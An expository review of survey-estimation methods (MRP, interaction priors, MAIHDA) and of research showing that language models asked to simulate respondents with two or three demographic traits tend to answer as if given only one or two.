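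In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the random walk did best with 12 age groups. When the sample had 100 respondents and too many of them were old, it reduced the error for middle-aged people by close to 10 points. With 1,000 respondents, the improvement was a few points for most of the age groups that the sample over- or under-represented. There was no significant improvement with three or six age groups, because fewer groups were short of data and needed information from their neighbours. A similar prior for neighbouring districts of Massachusetts also helped. When the researchers simulated opinion with no geographical pattern, that prior gave nearly the same estimates as the usual one, so in that test it did not produce a false pattern.

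All these models and the simulated opinions included only main effects. Gao and colleagues suggest extending the method to interactions but did not try it. The estimate for Hispanic women in their seventies could then draw directly on data from Hispanic women in their sixties, which would help if the interaction changes gradually with age.

Goplerud and colleagues (2018) choose among many interactions in another way, by including every pair of traits and using a sparse prior, which removes many small interactions and shrinks large ones much less. A normal prior shrinks all the shifts in a batch according to the same σ, so one large interaction among many negligible ones loses most of its size unless its cell has plenty of respondents. A sparse prior suits that case better, but distinguishing the large interaction from chance still requires enough respondents.

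### Comparison with machine learning

Some researchers have replaced the regression step of MRP with machine-learning methods, which can find interactions without the analyst having to list them. Several of these methods use decision trees. A tree might split respondents by sex and then split only the women by age, which gives age a different effect for women than for men.

An earlier study of Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up the predictions of many small trees, reported errors about 20 to 30 per cent lower than ordinary MRP. Goplerud found that a mistake in the study's code had added random noise to the MRP estimates. He then repeated the comparison on Buttice and Highton's 89 policy questions. His "deep" model added an interaction for every pair of traits, including pairs with state, and one three-way interaction between age, education and a combined category of gender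 and race.

With 1,500 respondents, the average error for states was 4.5 per cent larger with ordinary MRP than with BART, and 2.6 per cent larger with the deep model. If the error with BART were 4 points, it would be about 4.2 with ordinary MRP and 4.1 with the deep model. Between 3,000 and 6,000 respondents, the deep model was slightly more accurate than BART, and at 10,000 it was slightly less accurate. Overall, each was more accurate than the other about half the time. Adding interactions to MRP reduced the error by only 1 to 3 per cent at most sample sizes, although the deep model was more accurate than the ordinary one in roughly 60 to 70 per cent of comparisons.

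Goplerud also combined the deep model with four other methods: LASSO, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero; k-nearest neighbours, which averages the answers of the most similar respondents; and random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. The procedure chose the weighted average of the five methods that best predicted answers not used for fitting. The deep model received the largest weight in samples of more than 1,500 respondents, and over 40 per cent of the total weight in samples of 5,000 or more. A well-designed combination usually did better than any single method.

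Adding interactions gave only a small gain in estimates for whole states. Poststratification averages over many cells, so an error of 10 points in a cell that makes up 2 per cent of a state changes the state's estimate by only 0.2 points. Errors in different cells can also cancel out. Interaction terms might matter much more for estimates of single cells, as Ghitza suggested, but Goplerud did not compare the methods on those estimates.

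### Cells without respondents

A larger σ does not change the estimate for a cell with no respondents. In the table for older women, that estimate is 69 per cent for every value of σ. The survey shows how much the interactions vary across cells, but not whether this cell lies above or below its additive prediction, so the best guess for its interaction is zero.

A multilevel model can predict support in a group with no respondents by using interactions estimated from other groups. Suppose a survey includes no Hispanic women over seventy, and the main effects alone predict 45 per cent support, a log-odds of −0.2. The model can still estimate the interaction between each pair of traits from younger Hispanic women, non-Hispanic women over seventy and Hispanic men over seventy. If these three interactions add 0.4 in total to the log-odds, the prediction rises to 0.2, or 55 per cent. There are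 no data on the three-way interaction, so the model sets it to zero.

If the true figure is 70 per cent, the estimate is 15 points too low, and the stated uncertainty may not reveal the error. With a σ of 0.2 for triples, and ignoring the uncertainty in the other terms, the 95 per cent interval runs from 45 to 64 per cent. The interval is based on how far a typical cell of this kind departs from the prediction, and this cell is unusual. Even if the cell had 30 respondents, with 70 per cent in favour, the estimate would rise only to 58 per cent.

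Structured priors change the value the model falls back on. The prior of Si and colleagues narrows the interval if one of the three traits has little effect of its own, even though the interaction may be large. Smoothing across ages would replace the interaction estimate of zero with one from Hispanic women in their sixties, which would be an improvement only if their interaction had the same direction. The simulations do not show how often either prior would miss a real interaction in an empty cell. Gao and colleagues simulated answers without interactions, as did Si and colleagues in their main test with many empty cells. Si and colleagues included interactions in a smaller test, but reported the errors for broader groups, in which other cells had respondents.

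## How far real opinion departs from the sum of its parts

A model that pulls small cells toward an additive prediction works well only if real interactions are small. Simulated surveys cannot show how large real interactions are, because the statistician running the simulation chooses their size. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured interactions in real answers, as a benchmark for simulated respondents.

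Their data come from 15 rounds of the American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Each round had 67 to 128 fixed-choice questions, on subjects including crime, religion, COVID-19 and artificial intelligence. For each question, they calculated the survey-weighted distribution of answers in every cell that was defined by up to three of the seven variables and had at least 20 respondents.

### Tilts and distances

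A group's tilt is the difference between its answer distribution and the whole population's on the same question. One question was about worry over paying bills:

| | A lot (%) | A little (%) | Not at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 34 | 40 | 26 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 12 | 43 | 45 |
| Tilt (points) | −22 | +3 | +19 |

The size of a tilt is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is (22 + 3 + 19)/2 = 22 points, or 0.22. Halving the sum avoids double counting, because a person who changes their answer leaves one option and joins another. For high earners to match the population, 22 per cent of them would have to change their answer.

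Most tilts are much smaller. The average was 0.039 for gender, 0.071 for party, 0.080 for race and 0.088 for religion. Religion had the largest tilts in most rounds, but race had the largest on crime and the economy, and party had the largest only in the political rounds. These averages give small groups the same weight as large ones. Because small groups show some tilt by chance alone, noise may partly explain why race and religion rank above party.

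The amount of noise is easy to work out. The error in each option's share is roughly normal, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the average absolute size of a normal error is √(2/π), or 0.8, times its standard error. The expected distance between a sample of n people and the group it comes from is therefore

½ × √(2/(πn)) × the sum of √(p(1 − p)) over the options.

For a question with four equally popular options, this distance is about 0.15 with 20 respondents and 0.07 with 100. So even in a cell with 100 people, chance can produce a distance as large as a typical tilt.

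### Whether two tilts add up

Suppose people under 30 have a tilt of +10, −2 and −8 on the question about bills. Adding this to the high earners' tilt gives −12, +1 and +11, so the additive prediction for high earners under 30 is 22, 41 and 37 per cent.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested such predictions for every pair of traits with at least 100 respondents. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tilts have exactly the same direction, whatever their sizes, to compare the cell's actual tilt with the sum of the two separate tilts and with each tilt alone. They counted a win for the sum if it matched the cell's direction better than either single tilt did.

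The sum won 44.4 per cent of 236,752 contests. This is weak evidence against additivity, because the sum has to beat the better of two single tilts, and small errors can decide the result. Suppose a survey finds 23, 42 and 35 per cent among high earners under 30. The additive prediction is off by only 2 points, while the distribution for all high earners is off by 11. But the single tilt still wins, because the cell's tilt of −11, +2 and +9 has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the high earners' tilt and 0.995 with the sum.

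As a benchmark, Rennard and Xypolopoulos created artificial cells whose true opinions were exactly additive. They drew a random sample from each, the same size as the corresponding real cell, and ran the same contest. The sum won 49.3 per cent of the time, so its score on real opinion was about nine tenths of its score under perfect additivity.

The remaining gap, which the paper attributes to noise, seems at least as likely to reflect a small real departure from additivity. The artificial cells already include sampling noise, and the gap hardly shrinks when the samples are larger. In cells with at least 200 respondents, the sum won 47.8 per cent of contests, compared with 52.5 per cent for the artificial cells.

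The contest ignores the size of the tilts, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos also estimated how much weight each trait carries:

cell's tilt ≈ a × first trait's tilt + b × second trait's tilt.

Both weights would be 1 if opinion were perfectly additive, while if only one trait mattered, its weight would be 1 and the other's 0. The median was 0.95 for each weight and 1.83 for their sum, so both traits usually count almost in full. These medians exclude about 6 per cent of cells, where the two tilts were too similar to separate the weights.

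Weights slightly below 1 do not necessarily indicate an interaction, because adding the tilts of correlated traits such as race and party counts some of the same effect twice. A regression that estimates the two effects jointly would avoid the double counting.

The choice between percentages and log-odds matters less here than in the examples of cells near 0 or 100 per cent. Most single-trait tilts are only a few points, and the two scales give similar predictions for tilts that small, except for options that few people choose. In 15 per cent of the pair cells with at least 100 respondents, adding the tilts gave some option a negative share, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos replaced with zero before rescaling the rest.

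### Why additive groups still become more distinctive

Groups defined by more traits differ more from the population. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this by squaring the difference for each answer option, adding the squares and subtracting the amount expected from sampling noise. The average was 0.0082 for groups with one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, which is about 2.5 times the one-trait average.

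Addition alone can produce this increase, so it is not by itself evidence of interactions. Suppose three unrelated traits each raise support by 3 points in half the population and lower it by 3 in the other half. The squared difference for any one trait is 9. Crossing two traits gives four equal cells, at +6, 0, 0 and −6, with an average squared difference of (36 + 0 + 0 + 36)/4 = 18. Crossing all three gives two cells at ±9 and six at ±3, with an average of (2 × 81 + 6 × 9)/8 = 27. The average triples without any interaction, which is slightly more than the measured increase of 2.5 times. Without squaring, the measured increase is about 1.6 times, the square root of 2.5.

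Pair cells were, on average, slightly less distinctive than addition predicts, although interactions between traits could have made them more so. The squared difference from the population averaged 0.0008 lower for a pair than for the sum of its two tilts (95 per cent interval 0.0006 to 0.0011 lower), which is about a twentieth of the average for pairs. Double counting would produce a shortfall of this kind. The average cannot show that every interaction is small, because interactions that push some cells further from the population can offset others that pull cells back towards it.

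### Predicting a cell from its two traits

Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how far off the additive prediction would be. They took the survey's distributions for each single trait, added the two tilts, and compared the result with the survey's distribution for the pair. Over about 336,000 combinations of cell and question, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.062, and the median was 0.05.

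Much of this distance is noise in the small cells. Splitting the respondents in each pair cell into two random halves gave an average distance of 0.120 between the halves. The paper describes the prediction's error of 0.062 as below this noise floor, but the comparison is lenient because each half has only half the respondents and both halves are noisy. By the paper's formula, the expected distance between a full cell's sample and the truth is half as large, or 0.060. A perfect prediction would miss the survey's figures by about that much, so an error of 0.062 is still very good.

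This fit may be too good, because the people in a pair cell also belong to the two single-trait groups. If a sample includes unusually worried young high earners, the figures for the young and for high earners rise too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the test using half of the respondents for the single-trait tilts and the other half for the pair. The average distance rose to 0.106, compared with 0.134 between the halves.

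This stricter test gives a rough limit on the size of interactions. A perfect prediction would miss a half-sample by about 0.134/√2 = 0.095. If independent errors combine as squares, the remaining error is √(0.106² − 0.095²), or about 0.05. Some or all of that could be noise in the single-trait tilts, since measuring them from two groups of 400 people would add about that much error on a question with four options. The typical pair cell is therefore probably within 5 points of its additive prediction. A cell's own sample would need about 190 respondents to be that accurate on a question with four equally popular options. For a cell of 30, adding two well-measured tilts is usually much more accurate than reporting the cell's own answers.

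An error of 5 points would still matter for some purposes, because the squared differences imply that a pair cell's true tilt is only around 10 points on average. This method also measures tilts from the population average, so each cell's departure can be much smaller than the difference of differences. In the tax example, each cell's departure was 2.5 points and the difference of differences was 10.

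### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists have studied the same question for health using a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Clare Evans first proposed its present form in 2015. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) explain in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* how to apply it to strata, their term for cells that combine traits such as sex, race and income.

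The analyst fits two multilevel models. The first has no traits as predictors and only divides the variance in the outcome into variance between cells and variance among individuals within them. The variance partition coefficient (VPC) is

VPC = between-cell variance / (between-cell variance + within-cell variance).

A VPC of zero means that the cells' averages do not differ, and a VPC of 100 per cent means that everyone in a cell has the same outcome. The second model adds a main effect for every trait but no interaction terms, so any remaining difference between cells is a departure from the additive prediction. The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the share of the original between-cell variance that the main effects explain:

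PCV = (between-cell variance before − between-cell variance after) / between-cell variance before.

The remainder, 1 − PCV, is the share due to interactions.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on blood sugar in 33,000 people, divided into 384 cells by sex, race, education, income and age. The between-cell variance was 9.33 and the within-cell variance 90.26, for a VPC of 9.4 per cent. Adding the main effects reduced the between-cell variance to 0.80, so the PCV was 91.4 per cent.

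Analyses of real data usually give similar figures. *The relationship and heterogeneity of family participation and social participation*, a study of older adults, reports a median PCV of 92.92 per cent in earlier health research and 85.33 per cent in its own data. The earlier results ranged from −37.93 to 99.85 per cent. A negative value means the estimated variance between cells increased after the main effects were added. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* attributes 86 per cent of the variation between cells to main effects and 14 per cent to interactions. It also reports one cell with a relatively large interaction.

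The agreement with the Pew data is encouraging because the outcomes and methods differ. But interactions can still matter when the PCV is high. In the tax example, the four cells have a variance of 218.75 (in squared percentage points), and their departures from additivity have a variance of only 6.25. The PCV would be 97 per cent, even though the gap between women and men is twice as large among older people as among younger ones.

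An analyst who looks only at the PCV can also miss a single exceptional cell. Suppose one of the 384 cells in the blood-sugar example differed from its additive prediction by 10 units, about the standard deviation among individuals. That difference would add 100/384 = 0.26 to the between-cell variance and lower the PCV by less than 3 percentage points.

A common objection is that the method hides such cells by shrinking their estimates toward the additive prediction. With the variances in the example, the method keeps only 0.80/(0.80 + 90.27/20), or 15 per cent, of any apparent interaction in a cell of 20 people. A real departure of 5 units would appear as less than 1 unit on average. In a cell of 100 people it keeps 47 per cent, and 72 per cent of the 384 cells had fewer than 100 people. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for small cells are conservative, and recommend checking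 whether the smallest cells all belong to the same minority.

The objection is weaker against the PCV, because the model estimates the between-cell variance after allowing for sampling noise and does not calculate it from the shrunken averages. The analyst can therefore learn roughly how much interaction there is across all cells without knowing which small cells have it.

Shrinkage does not prevent false alarms either. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) applied MAIHDA to 30 synthetic datasets with no planted interactions. They built the datasets from language models' questionnaire answers and rounded the results to a few answer categories. MAIHDA flagged at least one of the 738 cells in 29 of the 30 datasets. Not all of these flags were mistakes, because rounding itself moved about three cells per dataset away from additivity, but the result is a reason not to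 treat every flagged cell as a discovery.

Researchers also dispute what the remaining differences mean. *Understanding unequal ageing* recounts that Lizotte and colleagues questioned what they reveal about intersectional advantage or disadvantage, and that Evans and colleagues rejected the criticism. One reason for caution is that a cell's departure from an average of all cells measures something different from the extra disadvantage of Black women compared with white men, and the two can differ in size.

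### Exceptions in particular groups and questions

The Pew results are averages over many questions, so a few large interactions would barely change them. Most survey questions may have no interaction worth reporting. If one in every hundred combinations of cell and question were a further 0.30 from its additive prediction, the average would rise by only 0.003. Some exceptions are important, such as the 2008 rise in turnout among young minority voters, which young whites hardly shared, and a gender gap in climate opinion that reverses between groups. A researcher interested in one question should therefore test whether additivity holds for it, even if additivity is a good starting assumption.

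The evidence is also weakest for the smallest groups. The analysis excluded cells with fewer than 20 respondents, and the contests and weights required at least 100. Since a single round includes only about thirty Black Republicans, they count towards the average distance of 0.062 but not towards the other two results. Whether smaller groups are less additive is an open question. Black Republicans, for example, may have joined a party that is unusual for their race because their opinions were already unusual. If so, their race would predict their answers less well than it does for others.

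The tests of additivity in human opinion all concern pairs of traits. For three traits, Rennard and Xypolopoulos report the growth in distinctiveness, which is consistent with addition but does not test it. These results therefore give little direct evidence about Hispanic women over seventy, except that interactions between two of those traits are usually small.

When Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided the survey rounds into two sets, 84 per cent of the respondents in the smaller set were also in the larger one. Similar results in both sets therefore show that the pattern holds for different questions, but not that it would hold for a new sample of people. The surveys were also American and in English. Every question had fixed answer options, so two groups that chose the same option for different reasons look identical in the data.

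For multilevel models, the results suggest a small prior value of σ for interactions, with enough flexibility to allow a few large ones. Weak interactions may also be a second reason, besides the averaging of cells into states, that Goplerud gained so little from adding interactions to MRP.

### Intersectionality as a theory of experience

These findings may seem to contradict the theory of intersectionality. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989 in a critique of American anti-discrimination law. Rahul and colleagues quote her description of the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". As a prediction about survey answers, this would mean that Black women's opinions differ from the population's by more than the race and gender tilts combined. Pairs of traits in the Pew data do not generally have such an excess.

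But Crenshaw's claim concerns how people are treated and how institutions work. Evans and colleagues distinguish between exposures, such as a form of discrimination directed only at Black women, and their effects on a measured outcome. An exposure can be unique to one group without producing a statistical interaction in a particular outcome. Answers to questions about the national economy or trust in scientists might not reflect it, and national surveys rarely include questions about experiences unique to one small group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their test neither captures nor contradicts this account of intersectionality.

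Evans and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of interactions neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences. They regard intersectionality as a framework for asking questions more than a theory to be tested. On this view, the Pew results are not evidence against the framework, but for the same reason, finding an interaction would not be strong evidence for it. Narrower claims can still be tested, such as the claim that a certain group's views on policing cannot be predicted from its race and gender separately. Testing them requires questions on which the group's particular experience would affect the answer, and enough respondents from the group to measure the difference.

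## What a model does when given two or three traits

If older women's opinions are roughly the sum of a shift for age and a shift for sex, a model that uses both traits should give roughly that sum too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether simulated respondents do this. They used eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and the smaller, openly available Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

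They asked for a distribution of answers for each profile and question. There were 31 profiles with one trait, 405 with two and 1,355 with three, plus one for the average American. The project produced about 21 million simulated distributions, 15.7 million of them for the main test and the rest for checks.

The eight models were not all tested on the same material. GPT-4o received no three-trait profiles. Because of the cost, the two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered only two of the 15 survey rounds, one about local crime and personal worries and the other about science. Their results rest on 143 questions, and neither round was explicitly political. Most of the detailed findings concern GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap enough to run in full.

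### Profiles with one trait

A simulated group's tilt is the difference between the model's answer for the group and its answer for the average American. On the question about paying bills, GPT-4o-mini gave high earners a tilt in roughly the right direction but two and a half times as large as the real one, 0.55 instead of 0.22. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents had a real tilt of 0.23, but the model's answer for them was identical to its answer for the average American.

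| Trait | Average real tilt | Average tilt from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the effects of gender and party, and made party the strongest trait on 12 of the 15 subjects. Its figures for race and religion look accurate, but sampling noise tends to make the measured effects for small racial and religious groups larger than the true ones. The model may therefore exaggerate these effects too, though by less.

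### Tracing the errors

A model's answer for a pair of traits does not by itself show which traits influenced it, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos examined the model error, the difference between the simulated group's answer distribution and the real group's. A model tends to make a characteristic error for each trait, so if it uses both traits, both errors should appear in its answer for the pair.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 per cent of the public would answer "support", 40 per cent "oppose" and 10 per cent "not sure". Suppose also that the model is right about the public as a whole, and that real opinion is exactly additive.

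| Profile | Real answers (%) | Model's answers (%) | Model error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 50 and over | 54, 36, 10 | 66, 24, 10 | +12, −12, 0 |
| Women | 50, 36, 14 | 50, 26, 24 | 0, −10, +10 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 54, 32, 14 | 66, 24, 10 | +12, −8, −4 |

The first two errors add up to +12, −22 and +10. The test uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of the error for older women with that of this sum (0.69), the age error (0.94) and the sex error (0.19). The age error is the closest match, so the pair counts as collapse, in which a model given several traits answers as if it had received only one or two. A model that added both shifts would have answered 66, 10 and 24 per cent, and its error would have matched the sum exactly.

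Although this model ignored sex completely, its error for older women doesn't exactly match its age error, because real older women differ a little from older people in general. The method works as long as real tilts are small compared with the model's errors. In the study, the tilts were about 0.04 to 0.09, and the errors on pairs were about 0.24 to 0.35.

### Calibrating the result

For GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two single errors beat the sum in 78.4 per cent of about 336,000 comparisons. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how an additive model would score. As in the comparison for real opinion, the sum has to beat the better of two alternatives. The model's answers also vary between runs by an average distance of 0.12, and in 35 per cent of the comparisons the two similarities were within 0.01 of each other.

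Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same contest on artificial pairs. To imitate a perfectly additive model, they added GPT-4o-mini's two measured single errors and then some noise, taken from the differences between four repeated runs. To imitate a fully collapsed model, they used only the larger of the two errors, plus noise. The better single error won 40.3 per cent of contests for the additive model and 84.3 per cent for the collapsed one. An index places the actual result between these points:

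(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87,

where 0 means additive and 1 means collapsed.

The table gives the index for each model, calculated with reference points from the model's own run-to-run noise. This version puts GPT-4o-mini at 0.86.

| Model | Single error beats sum, two traits (%) | Index, two traits | Sum wins, three traits (%) | Index, three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two rounds) | 79.1 | 0.90 | 8.9 | 0.94 |
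| Claude Sonnet 5 (two rounds) | 77.8 | 0.83 | 8.6 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9 | 0.85 | 8.6 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 0.86 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3 | 0.84 | 9.2 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 0.95 | 10.0 | 0.94 |

The models differ greatly in size and age, but their results for pairs are similar. Noise in the survey figures does not explain these results, since GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 78.4 to 77.3 per cent when the analysis was limited to cells with at least 200 respondents.

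A model could get an index of 0.87 in more than one way. It could collapse to one trait in 87 per cent of pairs and add the two traits' effects perfectly in the rest, or it could rely heavily on one trait in every pair.

The contest also cannot distinguish dropping a trait from giving it little weight. In the invented example, suppose the error for older women contained the whole age error and 30 per cent of the sex error. It would then be +12, −15 and +3, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the age error and 0.96 to the sum. The pair would count as collapsed even though sex had some influence. A model that used both traits at half strength would count as additive, because cosine similarity ignores size.

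Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge this and also estimate how much weight each single-trait error carries in the pair's error. Across seven models, the larger weight typically made up 88 per cent of the total. The weaker trait may therefore retain a small influence in many pairs, so "collapse" may slightly overstate the effect.

### Three traits and longer profiles

With three traits, the sum of all three errors is tested against six alternatives, which are the error for each single trait and the error for each pair. The sum won only 7.8 to 10.0 per cent of contests. With so many alternatives, it would win only 67.2 per cent even for a perfectly additive model, and 6.6 per cent by chance for a collapsed one. GPT-4o-mini's score of 7.8 per cent gives an index of (67.2 − 7.8)/(67.2 − 6.6) = 0.98.

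The three-trait answer most closely matched one of the pairs in 52 to 66 per cent of cases, and a single trait in about a third. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models can take account of only one or two traits. Two may be an overestimate, because the error for a pair usually resembles the error for one of its traits. A three-trait answer that matches a pair therefore does not necessarily reflect both traits.

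Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested much longer profiles. They measured how much a model's answer changed when they altered one trait, first with that trait alone in the prompt and then with it inside a detailed profile. In models without instruction tuning, the effect within the profile was only 2 to 10 per cent as large. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the other traits or the length of the prompt had reduced the effect.

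*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal numerical representations of different personas. In one large model, the average distance between these representations fell by nearly 60 per cent as the profiles grew from age and gender to richer descriptions. The distance should have grown if the extra details made the personas more distinct. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports a related loss when models label texts, for example as toxic or offensive. Their agreement with human labels declined once the prompt contained more than one to three demographic attributes.

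Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, report results that seem at first to contradict the idea that one trait dominates. They gave eight models personas with 26 attributes, asked for judgements on 131 moral scenarios, and measured how much four of the attributes explained the answers. In seven of the models, the strongest of the four accounted for 29 to 41 per cent of their combined effect, not much more than the 25 per cent expected if all four mattered equally.

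But this measure pools many personas and scenarios. A model could rely only on gender for one answer and only on country for another, and no attribute would dominate overall. The combined effect was also tiny. Political ideology, for instance, explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. When the models wrote free-text introductions as the same personas, they mentioned gender in 89 per cent but social class in only 23 per cent.

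### The error common to all profiles

Much of a model's error has little to do with the traits in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini put 5.1 per cent of respondents in the "Refused" category, compared with 0.7 per cent in the surveys, and its answers for the average American were wrong in other ways too. This population-wide error was 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as the total error on a pair. As a result, even the error for an unrelated trait, one that was not in the prompt, had a median similarity of 0.84 to the pair's error, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single trait. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the population-wide error, the unrelated trait's similarity dropped to 0.28.

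The shared error also makes the simple sum an unfair prediction for an additive model, because the sum counts it twice. Suppose a model overstates support by 10 points for the whole public, 11 for women and 11 for older people. Each trait adds one point to the error, so an additive model would overstate support among older women by 12 points, although the two single errors add up to 22. The correct prediction is

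error for the pair = first trait's error + second trait's error − population error.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the contest with this correction. GPT-4o-mini's better single error now won 73.6 per cent of the time, and the reference points moved to 35.5 and 83.1 per cent, giving an index of 0.80. The corrected index ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across all eight models, so the evidence for collapse does not depend on the double counting.

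For this reason, two other figures in the paper are less convincing. Rennard and Xypolopoulos infer that models give a pair only one trait's worth of weight, because the error on a pair was typically 0.59 times the sum of the single errors, and the weights on the two single errors added up to about 1, compared with 1.83 for real groups. But in the example with errors of 10, 11 and 11 points, a perfectly additive model would have a ratio of 12/22, or 0.55, and weights adding up to about 1.1. The weights for real groups come from tilts, which contain no such shared error, so the two totals are not comparable.

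The uneven split between the weights is better evidence. Where GPT-4o-mini's two single errors pointed in clearly different directions, the larger weight still made up 82 per cent of the total.

A fairer comparison uses tilts for both the model and people. The model's tilts are differences between its own answers, so this version, like the audit by Rahul and colleagues, can test how a model combines traits without survey data. The sum of GPT-4o-mini's two tilts won 9.3 per cent of contests, compared with 44.4 per cent for real groups in the same cells. An additive model with GPT-4o-mini's noise would have won 29.7 per cent, so GPT-4o-mini's score was less than a third of the attainable score, compared with about nine tenths for real groups.

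### Prompts and memorised tables

The order of traits in the prompt does not seem to explain most of the collapse. The original prompts always listed traits in the same order, so a model might have based its answer on whichever came first. But when the researchers reversed the order, the same trait prevailed in 76 per cent of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. If position had determined the answer, the prevailing trait would have switched nearly every time.

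The prompt's wording mattered little. Rennard and Xypolopoulos replaced the instruction to act as a demographic researcher with a neutral task description and with a request to simulate individual people. In the two models they tested, these changes shifted how often the better single-trait estimate beat the two-trait estimate by about 2 percentage points at most. Telling the models explicitly to combine both traits, or to reason step by step before answering, didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 79.0 and 79.5 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 79.7 per cent to 83.1 with the explicit instruction and to 85.5 with step-by-step reasoning. These checks covered one or two survey rounds, and nobody varied the order of the answer options.

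The readout also made little difference. The rate stayed between 75.3 and 83.4 per cent across requested distributions, one persona per call and first-token probabilities, using up to five models. With one persona per call, each distribution came from only about ten answers, and this extra noise would raise even an additive model's rate to 54.9 per cent. The observed rate of about 78 per cent was still close to the 79.1 per cent expected from a collapsed model.

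Memorisation is another possible explanation. The public dataset OpinionQA contains single-trait groups' answers to these same Pew questions, but comparable tables for combinations of traits do not seem to exist. A model that had memorised the single-trait tables might recall the one for women or for older people when asked about older women, and so appear to collapse.

If memorisation were the main cause of collapse, collapse should be most common where the model's single-trait answers are most accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided GPT-4o-mini's pairs into three groups by that accuracy and found collapse rates of 78.5, 78.0 and 78.7 per cent. The models' single-trait errors were also far too large for word-for-word recall. Memorisation may still improve some answers, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of collapse.

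### Which trait survives

A model that had to drop a trait would do least harm by dropping the one that matters less. To test whether models do this, Rennard and Xypolopoulos recorded which trait's error dominated in each collapsed pair and counted that trait as the one the model had kept. The kept trait was the one whose real group differed more from the population in 53 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 52 per cent expected by chance. Party accounts for most of this small excess. Models kept party in 54 to 62 per cent of the pairs where it was the more distinctive trait, and in 42 to 47 per cent of the others.

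The five models that answered all rounds at every profile length kept gender 12.5 points more often than it was actually the more distinctive trait, and income 3.0 points more often. They kept religion 5.0 points less often and race 9.5 points less often. The deficit for race appeared on all 15 subjects, including racial issues. GPT-4o-mini had deficits of about 19 points for Black respondents, 22 for Hispanic respondents and 23 for Jewish respondents, and a surplus of 16 points for white respondents.

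A model that chose almost at random which trait to keep would produce much of this pattern, so these deficits do not by themselves show that models avoid race. If a model kept every trait half the time, a trait that was the more distinctive in 60 per cent of its pairs would have a deficit of 10 points, and one that was the more distinctive in 40 per cent would have a surplus of 10. White respondents make up most of the sample, so their answers cannot be very far from the average. Small minorities often differ more from it, partly because their views really are different and partly because their samples are noisy.

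The models' own tilts are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on the survey figures. When race was one of two traits, the tilt for the pair was closer to the race tilt than to the other trait's tilt in only 39 per cent of cases. The figure was 35 per cent for religion and 63 per cent for age. When party was paired with race, the tilt for the pair was closer to the party tilt in 73 per cent of cases, and when party was paired with religion, in 72 per cent. When party was paired with age, education or income, the tilt was usually closer to that of the other trait. Race and religion do seem to have less influence than other traits when a prompt combines traits.

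Earlier work cited in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that political ideology affected simulated answers most and gender least. This is compatible with the surplus for gender, because gender affects real opinion so little that even a weak influence on simulated answers can be too much. The surplus depends on the questions. In the two rounds that the newest models answered, it was only 2.3 points for the older models, and GPT-5.5 had a deficit of 1.0 points. The race deficit in those rounds was 7.3 points for the older models, 6.2 for GPT-5.5 and 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

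### Before and after tuning

Developers often train models to be careful about sensitive subjects, which might explain why race and religion lose influence. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with its base model, which has had no instruction tuning or training on human preferences. They wrote the task as a database of survey records for the base model to complete, beginning with two sample records about weather forecasts and commuting. They gave the tuned model the same text so that only the training differed.

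The base model already had a deficit of 10.8 points for race and 5.3 for religion. Tuning changed these by +0.6 and −0.6 points, and switching to the usual chat format made almost no further difference. The comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 5.9 points for race or 2.7 for religion. It could have missed a modest effect of tuning, but tuning did not create most of either deficit.

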